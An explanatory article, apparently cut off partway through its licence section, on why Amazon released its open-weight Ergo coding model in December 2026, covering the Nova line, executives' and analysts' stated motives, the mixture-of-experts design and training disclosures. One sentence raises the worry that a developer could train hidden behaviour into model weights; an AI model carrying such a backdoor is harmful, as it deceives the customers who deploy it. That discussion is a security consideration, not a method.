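# Why Amazon released the Ergo open-weight model at re:Invent 2026

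## Amazon's AI business before Ergo

On 1 December 2026 Amazon released Ergo, a language model for software engineering and agent work, and let anyone download its trained parameters. Amazon's main AI business is renting out computing power, so it is not obvious why it builds models at all or why it gives this one away.

Amazon does this renting through Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud computing business, which sells storage, databases and processing time in data centres around the world. Amazon Bedrock is the AWS service for AI models. A company connects its software to Bedrock once and can then pay to use models from Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and other developers. AWS introduced Bedrock in 2023 and added a marketplace of 100 models in December 2024, according to *Amazon’s new AI cloud strategy is ripped straight from the e-commerce playbook* (Del Rey, 2024). AWS shows its new products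 each year at re:Invent, a conference in Las Vegas. Mzekandaba (2026) reported in *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo* that the 2026 themes were security, technology costs and AI agents.

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often short words or pieces of longer ones, and sellers price its use by the token. The developer pays for training before release, but running the trained model, called inference, costs money every time a customer sends a request. An agent is a model that repeatedly takes an action, such as opening a file or running a command, and uses the result to choose its next action. In agentic coding, the model plans a change to some software, edits the code, runs it, checks the outcome and tries again, with little human input. In an example from the launch post *Introducing Amazon Ergo* (Amazon, 2026), Ergo used a 31-word prompt to write a web page with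 a full chess game, including castling, en passant, the rules for draws and a computer opponent. A job like that takes far more tokens than a chat reply because the model has to reread its earlier steps, so buyers of agents care about speed and the price per token.

How a developer releases a model determines what customers can do with it. With a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, the customer sends text to a service that the developer runs or authorises, and gets text back. Some of these services let customers adjust the model with their own data, but customers never hold its trained parameters (the "weights"), and the developer can raise the price or retire the model. With an open-weight model, the customer downloads the weights and can, within the terms of the developer's licence, run the model on its own machines, keep sensitive data in-house, train the model further and continue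 using it for years. For a model to be "open-source" in the strict sense, the developer must also publish the training code and either the training data or a detailed account of it, under a licence that permits any use. Outsiders can then study how the model was made and, with enough money, rebuild it. Many people also use "open-source" for models that are only open-weight.

Ergo is the first open-weight model that Amazon developed internally, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026). *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026) reports that customers can use it through Bedrock or download the weights from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Amazon's earlier line, Nova, was closed.

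### Nova and the reasons for it

Amazon announced the first Nova models at re:Invent in December 2024. Amazon's paper *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (2025) describes Pro as a capable model for a wide range of tasks and Lite as a fast, low-cost model for processing images, video, documents and text. Micro handled only text and answered fastest, Canvas made images, and Reel made video. Amazon sold the models through Bedrock and let customers adapt them with their own data. Fortune (2024) reported that Amazon hoped this feature would attract enterprises.

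By then Amazon had put $8 billion into Anthropic, whose Claude models it already sold, and Goldman (2024), in *Amazon’s new Nova models are part of its master plan*, asked why Amazon wanted its own models. Amazon emphasised price most. It claimed that Nova cost 75% less than the top-performing competitors, and Andy Jassy, its chief executive, told the conference that the cost of computing "really matters" once organisations use AI at scale. Jassy also argued for choice. Amazon's own developers were using Claude, Meta's Llama, models from the French company Mistral and some home-grown ones, and he concluded that no single tool would ever win everywhere. Rohit Prasad, who then ran the AGI group, said Amazon's divisions needed things that, to his knowledge, Anthropic did not offer. Prime Video wanted recaps of past seasons, and the advertising business wanted a model that could generate video.

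Goldman, a journalist, added her own inference that Amazon did not want to depend on Anthropic or any other supplier. This motive is plausible, but her inference is weaker evidence than the reasons Amazon gave on the record.

Del Rey compared Nova to the own-brand products in Amazon's store. Outside merchants account for 60% of the goods sold there, and Amazon adds its own brands where the merchants leave a gap in range or price. On this view, Nova is a house brand that gives Bedrock customers a low-priced option alongside other developers' models. The analyst Ben Thompson, whom Goldman quotes, went further and thought AWS was betting that AI would become a commodity. Jassy's slides fit both readings, since they listed price first among Nova's features. Simon Willison, an independent AI researcher, ran a quick test and found Nova's price and performance competitive with Google's Gemini models.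 But some people in the industry thought performance mattered more than cost to developers who want reliable applications, and Goldman doubted whether Nova was good enough to make developers switch.

### Nova 2, Nova Forge and Nova Act

A year later, at re:Invent in December 2025, Amazon announced four Nova 2 models and two services to go with them. The models covered reasoning, speech, code and agent work. Two of them, Pro and Omni, were available only as previews, according to *Amazon Steps Forward*, a summary by the education company DeepLearning.AI. Omni took in text, images, video and speech and produced text and images.

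The first service, Nova Forge, let a company build its own variant of Nova. Forge gave customers checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) from the early, middle and late stages, along with datasets Amazon had curated. Customers could then mix in their own data before training was finished. Axios' *Amazon debuts Nova Forge and next-gen chips* lists Booking.com, Cosine AI, Nimbus Therapeutics, Nomura Research Institute, OpenBabylon, Reddit and Sony as early customers. Matt Garman, the chief executive of AWS, told Axios that customers kept asking for a frontier model or agent that understood their own data.

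Amazon promoted Forge by criticising the alternatives, including open-weight models. It argued that a company training an open-weight model further does so without the original training data, and that the model may get worse at basic skills such as following instructions. It also said that closed models allowed only shallow customisation and that building a model from scratch cost an enormous amount. The warning about open-weight models is technically sound, because a model that trains only on new material tends to lose some of what it learned before. The usual remedy is to mix old material back in. Twelve months later, Amazon recommended Ergo partly because customers can customise an open-weight model with their own data, the practice it had warned about.

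The second service, Nova Act, was for building agents that operate a web browser, clicking and filling in forms. Amazon claimed 90% reliability on workflows that early customers had built. The car-rental company Hertz and the password manager 1Password tried it. David Luan, who headed the lab behind Nova Act, also names Amazon.com as a user in CRN's *Amazon AI Lab Head, Nova Act Creator And Former OpenAI Exec Departs*.

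### The move under Peter DeSantis

On 17 December 2025 (Fortune, 2025), Jassy announced in a message to employees, which Amazon published, that Peter DeSantis would lead a new organisation combining the AGI group and its Nova models with chip design and quantum computing. In 27 years at Amazon, DeSantis had run EC2, the 2006 service that rents out virtual computers, and then the data centres. He had also led the purchase of Annapurna Labs, which designs Amazon's own chips, including the Trainium line for AI. Jassy's stated reason for the change was "the advantages of optimizing across models, chips, and cloud software and infrastructure". This reason for building models applies to Amazon as a cloud company, and Jassy and Prasad did not give it when they argued for Nova in 2024.

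Prasad left at the end of the year. Jassy put Pieter Abbeel in charge of the frontier model research team, "the team that builds the base model". Abbeel, a robotics researcher at UC Berkeley, had come to Amazon in 2024, when it hired the team of the start-up Covariant and licensed its technology. His team, called Frontier Model Research (FMR), later built Ergo. It is a little unclear when FMR began. Jassy wrote as if the team already existed and was getting a new leader, while The Next Web's *Amazon is winding down most of its Nova AI models* described it in July 2026 as a new effort.

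The first half of 2026 went badly for the rest of the AGI group. Luan left in February. In June DeSantis conceded to CNBC that Amazon's models "haven't been at the very frontier" for the largest and most demanding work. eWeek's *Amazon Cuts AGI Jobs While AI Spending Keeps Climbing* reports both this remark and his aim of building one of the most capable models available. In July Amazon cut jobs across the group and closed its AGI office in San Francisco. The Information first reported the closure, and a company spokesperson confirmed it to GeekWire. The office belonged to the AGI Lab, which Amazon had founded in December 2024 around several dozen people from Adept, a start-up Luan had co-founded. The lab had about 80 staff at its peak, and more than a dozen of the Adept hires had already left. Amazon said Abbeel's research would continue and Nova Act would stay on sale.

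Days later, on 28 July, Business Insider reported from unnamed sources that Amazon had begun winding down most of the Nova line. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Amazon Winds Down Most Flagship AI Models in Strategy Overhaul*, which relays that report, lists the high-end Premier and Omni models, Reel and Canvas as being wound down. Existing customers would keep their support, but money and staff were moving to FMR and to a new flagship model due at re:Invent. Nova 2 Lite, the speech model Nova 2 Sonic, Forge and Act would stay. The Next Web called this a retreat and added, without naming a source, that Amazon's models had cost too much to run for the value they returned, although Amazon had marketed Nova on its low price. An Amazon spokesperson denied that the company was retreating and said that models remained among the most important things it was working on.

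Amazon did not confirm the list of models in its reply to Reuters, but its documentation supports part of it. AWS's *Nova Premier* page for its European cloud gives 14 September 2026 as the model's end-of-life date, although another line on the same page gives 31 October as the earliest possible date. The practical risk of a closed model is that customers can no longer use it through Bedrock after such a date, whereas a company with downloaded weights could keep running the model.

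Amazon had decided to concentrate on one large model at least four months before it launched Ergo. Neither The Next Web nor the report in Asharq Al-Awsat mentioned that Amazon might release the weights, and Business Insider wrote that the model might still carry the Nova name.

### Who bought Nova

Nearly all the evidence suggests that Amazon's AI customers were already companies before Ergo, which counts against reading the release as a pivot towards business customers. Amazon sold Nova through Bedrock, a service for businesses and developers, and every early customer that Axios named for Forge and Act was an organisation. Jassy wrote in December 2025 that "tens of thousands of companies" were using the Nova models, though the figure doesn't show how much they used them or paid, and it may include firms that ran only one trial. SiliconANGLE's *Worker-bee AGI* (2025) argued after that month's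 re:Invent that AWS was betting on practical agents inside enterprises and declining to compete directly over the largest models. The claim about the largest models looks wrong given what FMR was about to build, but AWS did keep investing in enterprise agents. By July 2026 it had a $1 billion programme to place its engineers with businesses that were building them.

Individuals could try Nova free at nova.amazon.com, which Amazon (2026), in a guide updated that October, describes as a place to experiment and start building. The consumer product that used Amazon's models was Alexa, a voice assistant that Jassy says reaches hundreds of millions of people. Prasad told Goldman in 2024 that the team rebuilding Alexa around generative AI had access to Nova; Goldman described the rebuild as a long and less than successful slog. People who talk to Alexa do not choose the model behind it or pay for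 it by the token, and Amazon had no chatbot business on the scale of ChatGPT to turn away from. Nova 2's feature list already included coding and agents, so the larger changes in 2026 were that Amazon stopped giving priority to image and video generation, put its research effort into a single large model, and let customers keep a copy of the model.

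## What Amazon and the press said about the launch

Amazon said it let customers keep a copy of Ergo because they had asked for one. Its executives gave this reason in the re:Invent keynote, the launch post and interviews, along with others related to speed, cost and Amazon's own engineering. They said much less about how Amazon would benefit from the release, so most theories about that come from journalists and analysts.

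### An American open-weight model

Peter DeSantis introduced Ergo in the keynote. Millward gives his current title as senior vice president for foundational AI models, custom silicon and quantum computing, so he is responsible for both the model and the chips that run it. DeSantis said customers increasingly wanted to move their work to open-weight models. For the work most customers do, he said, this meant choosing from a few models from a few companies, mostly in China. Mzekandaba quotes him as saying customers worried about "continuity of supply, security and new regulations". He said they had told Amazon they wanted a competitive open model, which Millward's version of the quotation says should come "from a partner they trust".

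Neither journalist quotes DeSantis explaining these worries. Regulation is the easiest to understand, because a company that builds a product on a Chinese model may have to replace the model and retest the whole product if the US government restricts it. The security worry could be that a customer's text will reach a server in China, which the customer can prevent by running the model on its own machines or on an American cloud. It could also be that the developer trained some hidden behaviour into the weights. Running the model elsewhere doesn't remove that risk, so the customer needs a developer it trusts. The worry about continuity of supply is harder to understand, because no developer can take back weights that a customer has already downloaded. The customer can still lose access to the next version, which matters when models improve as fast as they do now.

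Matt Wood, the chief AI and technology officer of AWS, made the same case to Fried (2026) in *Amazon is entering the AI price wars*. He saw a gap for a capable open-weight model from "a trusted, U.S. based organization". Fried lists Nvidia, Meta and the start-ups Arcee AI and Reflection as existing American suppliers of open-weight models, and writes that US companies looking for an alternative to Chinese systems now have a wide choice. Wood's argument therefore depends on Ergo being more capable than the other American models. In Amazon's own tests, Ergo beat the other US open-weight models on all seven coding benchmarks that Amazon reported. If those results hold up, there was room for a better American model.

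Herrera (2026) points out in *Why Amazon isn’t done with AI models yet* that AWS also still sells Chinese models. Amazon evidently doesn't consider them too risky to offer. It presents Ergo's American origin as a feature that some customers will want, much as some want their data stored in a particular country.

DeSantis and Wood did not name any of these customers in the remarks that the press quoted. That is normal in a keynote, but it means listeners cannot check how many customers asked, or whether they asked for a new Amazon model in particular. A company worried about Chinese suppliers might have been just as happy with a better model from Nvidia or Meta on Bedrock. Mzekandaba reports that AWS made a stronger claim, that customers had wanted to see a model from Amazon itself.

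### Control and "context exhaust"

Amazon wrote in the launch post that customers had said open weights "put them in control of their AI", whether they wanted to run a model on their own hardware or customise it with their own data. DeSantis repeated this on stage, and Wood told Fried that businesses increasingly wanted to run models wherever they chose. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, wrote on X, "Fine-tune it, modify it, and build it into your commercial products".

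Customers who download the weights get this control, but they also take on work that AWS would otherwise do. Millward reports that AWS told them anyone who downloads, fine-tunes or self-hosts Ergo must evaluate and safeguard the result, including protecting the data that passes through it. A company that uses Ergo through Bedrock avoids most of this work, but AWS then runs the model.

Control alone is a weak reason for building Ergo. *AWS adds open-weight AI model Ergo for agentic coding and complex workloads* (Gillin, 2026) reports that Bedrock already offered more than 100 open-weight models before Ergo. A customer who cared only about holding the weights had plenty to choose from. Amazon also needs its other argument, that the good open-weight models were mostly Chinese, to explain why it had to add its own.

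TechCrunch's launch report, which Slashdot excerpts, gave more weight to privacy. TechCrunch wrote that Amazon designed Ergo to meet the need for a US-made model that lets companies protect their prompts and data, "otherwise known as 'context exhaust.'" The term refers to what a company leaves with a model provider through ordinary use.

Agents send a model's provider far more text than chat does. Suppose a bank uses an agent to fix a fault in its payment software. At each step the agent sends the model more source files, error logs, internal instructions and perhaps some customer records, because the model can only work with text it receives. After a few months of such jobs, the bank has given its provider a detailed account of how its systems work and where they fail. A contract may forbid the provider from keeping that text or training on it, but the bank has to trust the provider to comply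 and to keep intruders out. If the bank runs the model on its own machines, the text stays there.

TechCrunch presented this as the more important purpose of the model. The phrase "context exhaust" and the emphasis are both TechCrunch's, and Slashdot's excerpt does not quote anyone at Amazon using the term. The idea is close enough to what Amazon wrote about control that TechCrunch may only have been paraphrasing the company, but "context exhaust" shouldn't count as a separate reason that Amazon has stated publicly.

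The privacy argument explains why some companies would want Ergo's weights, but it also leaves open why Amazon would release them. The customers who gain the most privacy run Ergo on their own hardware, and they pay AWS nothing to do so. Customers who use Ergo through Bedrock still send their prompts to Amazon's machines, so they are trusting AWS with them. TechCrunch was also unsure how easy self-hosting would be at first, since Amazon had optimised Ergo for its own chips.

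### Speed, cost and Amazon's own engineers

Ron Diamant, a vice president in charge of chips at AWS, told TechCrunch that teams inside Amazon use Ergo when the time and cost of each task matter most, but that in other cases "we like using Claude". Jassy had described a similar mix of models in 2024.

Diamant's description of how his colleagues work suggests a reason for building the model, though he did not offer it as the reason for the release. Amazon writes a lot of software and designs its own chips, so it uses coding models heavily, and a fast, cheap model would be useful to it even if no customer paid for one. The launch post is consistent with this. Amazon drew its private test tasks from its own businesses, "ranging from retail to chip design", and the post compares time and cost per task, the two measures Diamant mentioned. However, it compares Ergo with Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese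 open-weight model, while Diamant's engineers were choosing between Ergo and Claude.

Internal use doesn't explain why Amazon released the weights, because its engineers would save as much time and money with a model that the company kept to itself or sold only through Bedrock.

In his keynote, DeSantis pitched Ergo to customers on speed and cost. The industry normally uses "frontier" for the most capable models, but he defined it as a combination of capability, speed and cost, and said that Ergo "hits the sweet spot of what most customers are using AI for today". This definition suits Amazon, since he also admitted that Ergo is slightly behind the newest closed models. He promised that the low price "isn't a promotion" and would last until Amazon found a way to cut it further.

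The definition is convenient, but there is also an argument for it. Wood told Fried that speed can improve results, because agents work in loops of generating, testing and refining. A model that needs ten minutes for each attempt at a fix gets six attempts in an hour, while one that needs twenty gets three. More attempts help when the agent can tell a good one from a bad one, as it often can with code by running tests. They help less with a legal memo, because no test will show that the agent has misread a clause. Amazon recommends Ergo for both kinds of work, but Wood's argument is much stronger for code.

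Wood also told Fried that Amazon plans to make more models, which is another reason to take Ergo seriously. He called Ergo the first product of a new "production line" for models that Amazon began building roughly 11 months earlier. That puts the start around January 2026, just after Jassy combined the model and chip teams under DeSantis. If Wood is right, Ergo is partly a first run of the equipment and the team, and some of the benefits Amazon hopes for will come only with later models. "We have high ambition for Ergo itself and future models," he said, but that statement doesn't commit Amazon to anything specific, and he didn't tell Fried whether Amazon would also release the weights of later models.

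### Outside readings

Herrera, a Fortune correspondent, considered the launch from investors' point of view. He writes that for most of the time since ChatGPT appeared, Amazon's main value in AI has been as a host for companies such as Anthropic, and that it "seemed to be stuck on the sidelines" in models. He reads this year's re:Invent as an attempt to show that Amazon can create value beyond infrastructure and to answer investors' questions about a strategy that has at times lacked focus. A lot of money is at stake, since Amazon expects to spend $220 billion on capital projects in 2026. No Amazon executive gave this reason on stage, and none would be likely to. Herrera's inference is believable, though a model that beat all its competitors would have impressed investors more easily.

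Herrera thinks Amazon is betting on efficiency and low prices, as it did in retail. Jason Anderson, an analyst at Moor Insights & Strategy, told him that Amazon had "figured that their play is on the cost side and on the efficiency side". Anderson added that Amazon realised it had to step back before it could move further forward, presumably referring to the cuts to the Nova line and the AGI group earlier in the year. On this view, Amazon dropped the models that weren't helping it compete and put its effort into competing on cost and efficiency, which it knows how to do successfully.

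Mike Gualtieri, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, said Amazon has often made its own versions of products it already sells from other companies, and that Ergo lets it attract customers with an open-weight model that isn't Chinese. He thought the model "keeps them in the model game, but it doesn't leapfrog anyone". DeSantis made a similar concession about how Ergo compares with the newest closed models. Gualtieri's assessment also counts against the idea that Amazon released Ergo to take the lead in AI, unless Amazon badly misjudged its own model.

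Gualtieri's comparison resembles the one Del Rey drew in 2024, when he likened the Nova models to the own-brand goods in Amazon's store. Two observers explained different launches in the same way, which is some evidence that Amazon's approach has been steady. But the comparison fits Ergo less well than Nova, because Amazon charges for its own-brand batteries and lets anyone download Ergo for free. It explains why Amazon would want a low-priced model of its own, but not why it would give one away.

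Fried's explanation for the free copy is that Amazon can give the model away and still make money by running it, which is harder for a company that only makes models. She says Amazon can also make AWS an especially attractive place to run the model by developing it together with its own chips. She does not attribute this analysis to anyone at Amazon. It accounts for the open weights better than the other outside readings do, because it identifies something Amazon would gain from them.

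Fried writes that Ergo could give businesses independence from Anthropic and OpenAI, but she also reports that Amazon will keep offering other companies' models, including Anthropic's. Amazon is therefore challenging those companies less directly than her headline's phrase "taking direct aim at AI giants" suggests. AWS earns money when a Bedrock customer chooses Claude, and Amazon owns part of Anthropic. Amazon benefits if Ergo gives customers a cheaper option for some jobs and gives Amazon more bargaining power with its suppliers, but it has little reason to want Claude to fail. Fried's comparison with Microsoft seems more useful. Microsoft had made a similar bet on cheaper models two weeks earlier, so Amazon may have been responding to pressure that all the large cloud companies felt.

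Amazon let customers adapt its closed Nova models, although an adapted Nova stayed on Amazon's service. Herrera therefore overstates a contrast when he writes that rival developers have worked on closed models that other companies can't fine-tune.

Two consulting firms that work with AWS gave Millward favourable but general comments. Chris Jangareddy, who leads AI and data for Deloitte's AWS practice, called Ergo "a step in the right direction". Deloitte had opened a practice for building applications on open-weight models in September, so the launch suits its plans. Sharan Gurunathan, vice president of innovation at Presidio, said that releases by companies like AWS confirmed the direction of the market. But Presidio has been testing open-weight models and models with fewer than 100 billion parameters, and is giving about 50 of its heaviest users more powerful laptops to run small models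 locally. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters and won't fit on a laptop. Gurunathan's remarks are evidence of interest in open weights and lower bills, but offer little evidence of demand for a model of Ergo's size.

### Whether the launch was a pivot

Euronews' headline, *Amazon launches new AI model Ergo in pivot to business-first approach* (2026), is the boldest description of the launch. The article's summary describes Ergo as a model for business and software development clients and as an alternative to Chinese open-weight models "at a time when the US is cracking down on Chinese tech". The part about China agrees with DeSantis and Wood. The summary wrongly dates the launch to Monday. Amazon dated its post 1 December, a Tuesday, and Fried and Mzekandaba also give Tuesday.

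Euronews published the article in many languages, and not every version describes a pivot. The Turkish version, *Amazon yeni yapay zeka modeli Ergo'yu tanıttı* (2026), also describes Amazon as switching to a business-focused strategy. The German version, *Amazon startet KI-Modell Ergo* (2026), calls Ergo an open flagship for corporate customers and mentions no change of direction. The headline of the Portuguese version, *Amazon lança modelo de IA Ergo e aposta em estratégia empresarial* (2026), describes the company as betting on a business strategy, which doesn't imply that it followed a different one before. An editor may have chosen "pivot" more because it is a lively word than as a considered judgement about Amazon's past.

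Amazon had been selling Nova to companies since 2024, so "pivot to business" is wrong if taken literally to mean that it had previously aimed its models mainly at someone else. PYMNTS's *Amazon Launches Nova AI Models for Business* described a Nova launch at re:Invent as a push to make advanced AI cheaper and more accessible for enterprises. When Amazon announced the Nova 2 models in December 2025, the title of its press release described Nova Forge as a service "for Organizations to Build Their Own Models". Herrera describes the old Amazon as a landlord for AI companies, which would also mean that its customers were businesses.

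Amazon changed what it sells to companies by releasing Ergo's weights and by winding down most of the Nova line in favour of one large model for coding and agents. Some employees called the wind-down "KTLO" mode, for "keep the lights on", according to The Next Web. The business already served companies before these changes, so "narrowing" would describe the wind-down better than "pivot".

The market for open-weight models had also changed. David DeSanto, the chief executive of the AI development platform Anaconda, told Gillin that open models "have gotten really, really close on quality" to closed ones, after a period when many people thought they were far worse. Gillin also reports growing interest among technology executives who want lower costs, more privacy and more flexibility. A company that had always sold to businesses could reasonably have released an open model in December 2026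 but not in December 2024, when fewer of its customers would have wanted one.

Euronews's wording is still defensible. Most people who have encountered Amazon's AI have done so at home. On its public AI news page, Amazon promotes Alexa+, the new version of its voice assistant, as a personal assistant that is free for Prime members in Canada, and advertises AI-powered alerts for Prime Day deals. To Euronews's general readers, a model for software engineers and legal departments looks like a departure.

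The "first" in "business-first" is also accurate if Euronews meant that business tasks now come first when Amazon designs a model. Amazon built the early Nova models for a wide range of tasks and then offered them to companies. It built Ergo around paid work from the start and tested it on jobs from its own divisions, and the uses it suggests are nearly all office tasks. But readers will probably take "pivot" to mean that Amazon has turned away from consumers, and Amazon is still promoting Alexa+ to them.

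### How far Amazon's statements can be trusted on motive

Everything Amazon's executives said at re:Invent was addressed to people they hoped would use the model, so it is good evidence of what Amazon thinks will sell. DeSantis, Wood and the launch post all stressed control and an American supplier, so Amazon has clearly concluded that enough customers care about those things. Public promises also constrain a company somewhat. Amazon could still raise the price, but customers would remember that DeSantis had said it was not a promotion.

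The same statements are much weaker evidence of motive, because a seller will claim that customers asked for a product whether or not that was the deciding reason. For example, Amazon warned against customising open-weight models while it was selling Nova Forge, then reversed its position when it launched Ergo. Each position suited the product it was launching at the time. The change may be sincere, since open models improved a good deal in between, but Amazon's statements alone can't establish that.

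Mzekandaba's quotes from DeSantis about Amazon's private tests match the launch post word for word, so at least some of his quoted statements are prepared company text. Wood's remarks to Fried make similar points. Because these statements all come from Amazon, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Outside data on what customers buy would be stronger evidence than another executive repeating the company's message.

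The admissions deserve more trust because they don't help to sell Ergo, except by making the speakers sound candid. DeSantis conceded that Ergo was not quite as good as the latest closed models, and Diamant said that Amazon's own teams still like Claude for some work. The two remarks are consistent, and they suggest that Amazon knew it did not have the best model and meant Ergo for jobs where time and cost matter more than a small gain in quality.

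Jassy's message to employees in December 2025 is useful because he wrote it almost a year before Amazon had Ergo to sell. In it, he said Amazon itself stood to gain from improving models, chips and cloud software together. Amazon published the message, so he knew that customers and investors would read it too. It is still the clearest statement from inside the company of why a cloud business would build models. However, a closed model would offer the same advantage, and Amazon's main stated reason for releasing the weights is still that its customers wanted them.

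## What the released files and licence show

Amazon released Ergo's weights in three versions, under a licence it wrote itself. The files and licence are more specific than the keynote about who can use the model and for what.

Ergo reads and writes only text. It does not accept images, according to TrustList's software directory entry, *Ergo*. An agent built on Ergo can edit code, read error logs and answer email, but it can't find a button in a picture of a web page, or read a scanned contract until other software has turned the scan into text. Amazon's Hugging Face page labels the model "coding" and "conversational" and lists English as its only language. These limits matter little to a software team but would matter a lot in a consumer assistant, because people often want to show an assistant a photo.

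EconoTimes' *Amazon Opens Amazon Ergo Weights, Reports Up to 2,200 Tokens per Second* (2026) gives Ergo's context window as one million tokens and its maximum output as 128,000. The context window is the most text the model can take into account at once, including its instructions, the files it has opened and its own earlier steps. If a line of code averages ten tokens, a million tokens is about 100,000 lines. Few chats come near that length, but an agent working on a large program for hours can.

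### How a mixture of experts works

Ergo is a transformer, the standard design for language models. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, the attention part first updates each token's list with information from earlier tokens. For example, it can update the list for a variable's name with information from the line that defined the variable. The feed-forward part then processes each list separately, and in a large model it holds most of the parameters.

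In an ordinary ("dense") transformer, every token uses the whole feed-forward part. A mixture of experts divides that part into many smaller networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Xie, Ahmad and Chu (2026) report in *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* that Ergo has 256 such experts and one more that every token shares. For each token, a small network called the router scores the 256 experts. The eight with the highest scores process the token, along with the shared expert. The layer combines their outputs and passes the result to the next layer, which has its own router and experts. Training determines what each expert does, and an expert rarely corresponds to a subject such as Python or contract law.

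This is how Ergo can have 1.1 trillion parameters and use only 55 billion of them, or 5%, for each token. Each token uses only 8 of the 256 experts, or 3.1%, but the figure for the whole model is higher because every token also uses the shared parts. Amazon's two totals can be used to estimate the size of those parts. If the shared parts have x billion parameters and the 256 experts together have y billion, then x + y = 1,100 and x + y/32 = 55, so the shared parts have about 21 billion parameters and the experts about 1,079 billion.

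Ergo's mixture-of-experts design reduces computation but not memory use. A model does roughly two operations per active parameter for each token, so Ergo does about 110 billion where a dense model of the same size would do 2.2 trillion. All 1.1 trillion parameters still have to stay loaded, because the next token may need any of the experts. A cloud company with thousands of customers has nearly all the experts in use at any moment, while a firm with 40 engineers needs just as much memory and leaves most of it idle. The design is therefore much more economical for a large host such as AWS than for a small company running its own copy. Amazon probably did not choose it to push customers towards Bedrock, since other developers build their largest open-weight models in the same way.

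Xie and colleagues, who write for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, call the architecture "very conservative". They found no architectural innovation in it more recent than DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, and praised Amazon for concentrating on its data instead. One of the two features that stood out to them was the function inside the experts, which replaces negative numbers with zero and squares the positive ones. Most open models use a more elaborate function, SwiGLU, which needs an extra block of weights. The simpler function avoids that block and produces many zeros that software can skip, so it mainly makes the model cheaper and faster to run, which fits DeSantis's sales pitch.

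The attention design also saves memory. In three of every four layers, each token attends only to a window of recent tokens, while in the fourth it can attend to all earlier tokens. A model has to store some numbers for every token it may attend to later, so with a million tokens in the context, three-quarters of Ergo's layers can discard nearly all of those numbers. This makes long agent jobs cheaper to run, with some risk that the model will miss a detail from far back.

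### Why Hugging Face says 598 billion

Hugging Face lists Ergo at 598 billion parameters, about half of Amazon's figure. The model is complete, and the lower number probably results from how the default files store the weights.

Developers usually train models with 16 bits, or two bytes, for each weight. Ergo's default files use a format named MXFP4, which stores each weight in four bits. Four bits can represent just 16 different values, so each block of 32 weights also has a one-byte scale, and the software multiplies each four-bit value by the scale of its block. Each byte of weight data holds two weights, so a program that counts each stored byte as one parameter will report about half of the real number.

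The published file sizes provide a check on this. TrustList gives the 16-bit version's size as 2.22 terabytes (TB), which at two bytes per weight is 1.11 trillion weights. Packed two to a byte, these weights would fill 555 billion bytes. One scale byte for every 32 weights adds about 35 billion, making 590 billion. That leaves 8 billion unexplained. Amazon plausibly left some layers unpacked, and each weight in those layers would count as one parameter instead of just over half of one. About 17 billion unpacked weights would account for the difference.

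The size of the default download, 626 gigabytes (GB), gives a second estimate of the number of unpacked weights. A 16-bit weight counts once in Hugging Face's total but takes up two bytes in the file, so the file's size in bytes should exceed that total by one for each unpacked weight. The file is 626 billion bytes and the total is 598 billion, which suggests 28 billion unpacked weights. Rounding could explain the gap between the two estimates. If the model has 1.10 trillion weights instead of 1.11 trillion, the first estimate rises to about 29 billion.

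Both estimates are also close to the 21 billion parameters that every token uses. Developers often keep those parameters at higher precision because an error there affects every token. Amazon therefore seems to have packed the experts and left most of the rest unpacked. This is an inference from the sizes, but it explains the label well, as well as why Hugging Face marks the same files both "mxfp4" and "8-bit precision".

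### What Amazon disclosed about training

Amazon described the training in its launch post, which TechPowerUp's *Amazon Announces Ergo, a 1.1 Trillion Parameter Open Model* reprints. It used large clusters of GPUs, the general-purpose chips of the AI industry, for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. For post-training, which teaches the model to follow instructions and carry out tasks, it used a mix of chips that included its own Trainium. Jassy had justified combining the model and chip teams by saying that optimising models and chips together would bring gains. Because Amazon pretrained Ergo on GPUs, any such gains must come mainly from post-training and from running the finished model.

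According to the post, the training system achieved 96% "goodput", the share of a cluster's time spent on useful work rather than on failures and restarts. It was also deterministic down to the last bit, so engineers could repeat a stretch of training and get exactly the same numbers, which helps in finding faults. Before the main run, Amazon trained a series of smaller models and used their results to predict how well the largest would perform. It reports that the predictions held almost exactly, even with a hundred times more computing power. This matters for the "production line" that Wood described, because a company that can predict the results of a large run wastes less money on failed ones.

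Amazon also compared the efficiency of Ergo's base model (the model before post-training) with that of Kimi K2 Base, and estimated that Ergo was ahead by a factor of 19.6 for code and 5.9 for documents. Efficiency here compares how much computing each model needs to predict unseen text equally well. The figure for code is impressive, but Kimi K2 dates from July 2025, and developers have found many savings since then. Amazon compared Ergo's base model with newer Kimi models by measuring prediction error directly. Ergo was slightly better on code, with an error of 0.1559 against 0.1564, and slightly worse than Kimi K3 on documents. The code comparison may overstate Ergo's advantage because it included Kimi K3.1 Pro after post-training, which usually makes a model somewhat worse at predicting raw text.

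Nobody outside Amazon can repeat these measurements, because neither of the two test collections is public. Amazon's account of the training also omits the total computing used, the number of training tokens and the sources of the text. Amazon has previously disclosed a little more about its sources. In the *Amazon Transparency Report*, compiled by Stanford CRFM, a research centre at Stanford University, Amazon said it had trained Nova on licensed, proprietary, open-source and publicly available data, including some it had gathered by crawling the web and some it had generated with models. It did not name any particular collections.

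Nvidia disclosed far more about Nemotron 3 Ultra, another American open-weight model with 55 billion active parameters. It published the data, recipes and simulated environments used to train the model, according to *Nvidia’s Nemotron Goes Big*. Ergo scores much higher than Nemotron in Amazon's tests, so most customers who just want a working model will prefer Ergo. A customer that needs to know what a model was trained on, perhaps because it worries about copyright, has a reason to prefer Nemotron.

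Because the data is missing, a company that fine-tunes Ergo will have to find or make substitute data to protect the model's basic skills. Amazon criticised open-weight models for this drawback when it promoted Nova Forge.

### What the licence allows

Amazon's licence terms are in *LICENSE.md*, which accompanies the weights. Cornelißen (2026) writes in *Amazon Ergo*, a German guide to the licence, that the terms are more generous than the licence's name suggests but do not amount to an open-source licence.

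Most companies can use Ergo internally, for research or in commercial products without paying Amazon. They can also fine-tune or otherwise change the model, and share or sell it, as long as they include the licence with every copy. They do not have to credit Amazon. KBY Technologies' *Amazon Ergo Open-Weight Model* describes the same freedoms.

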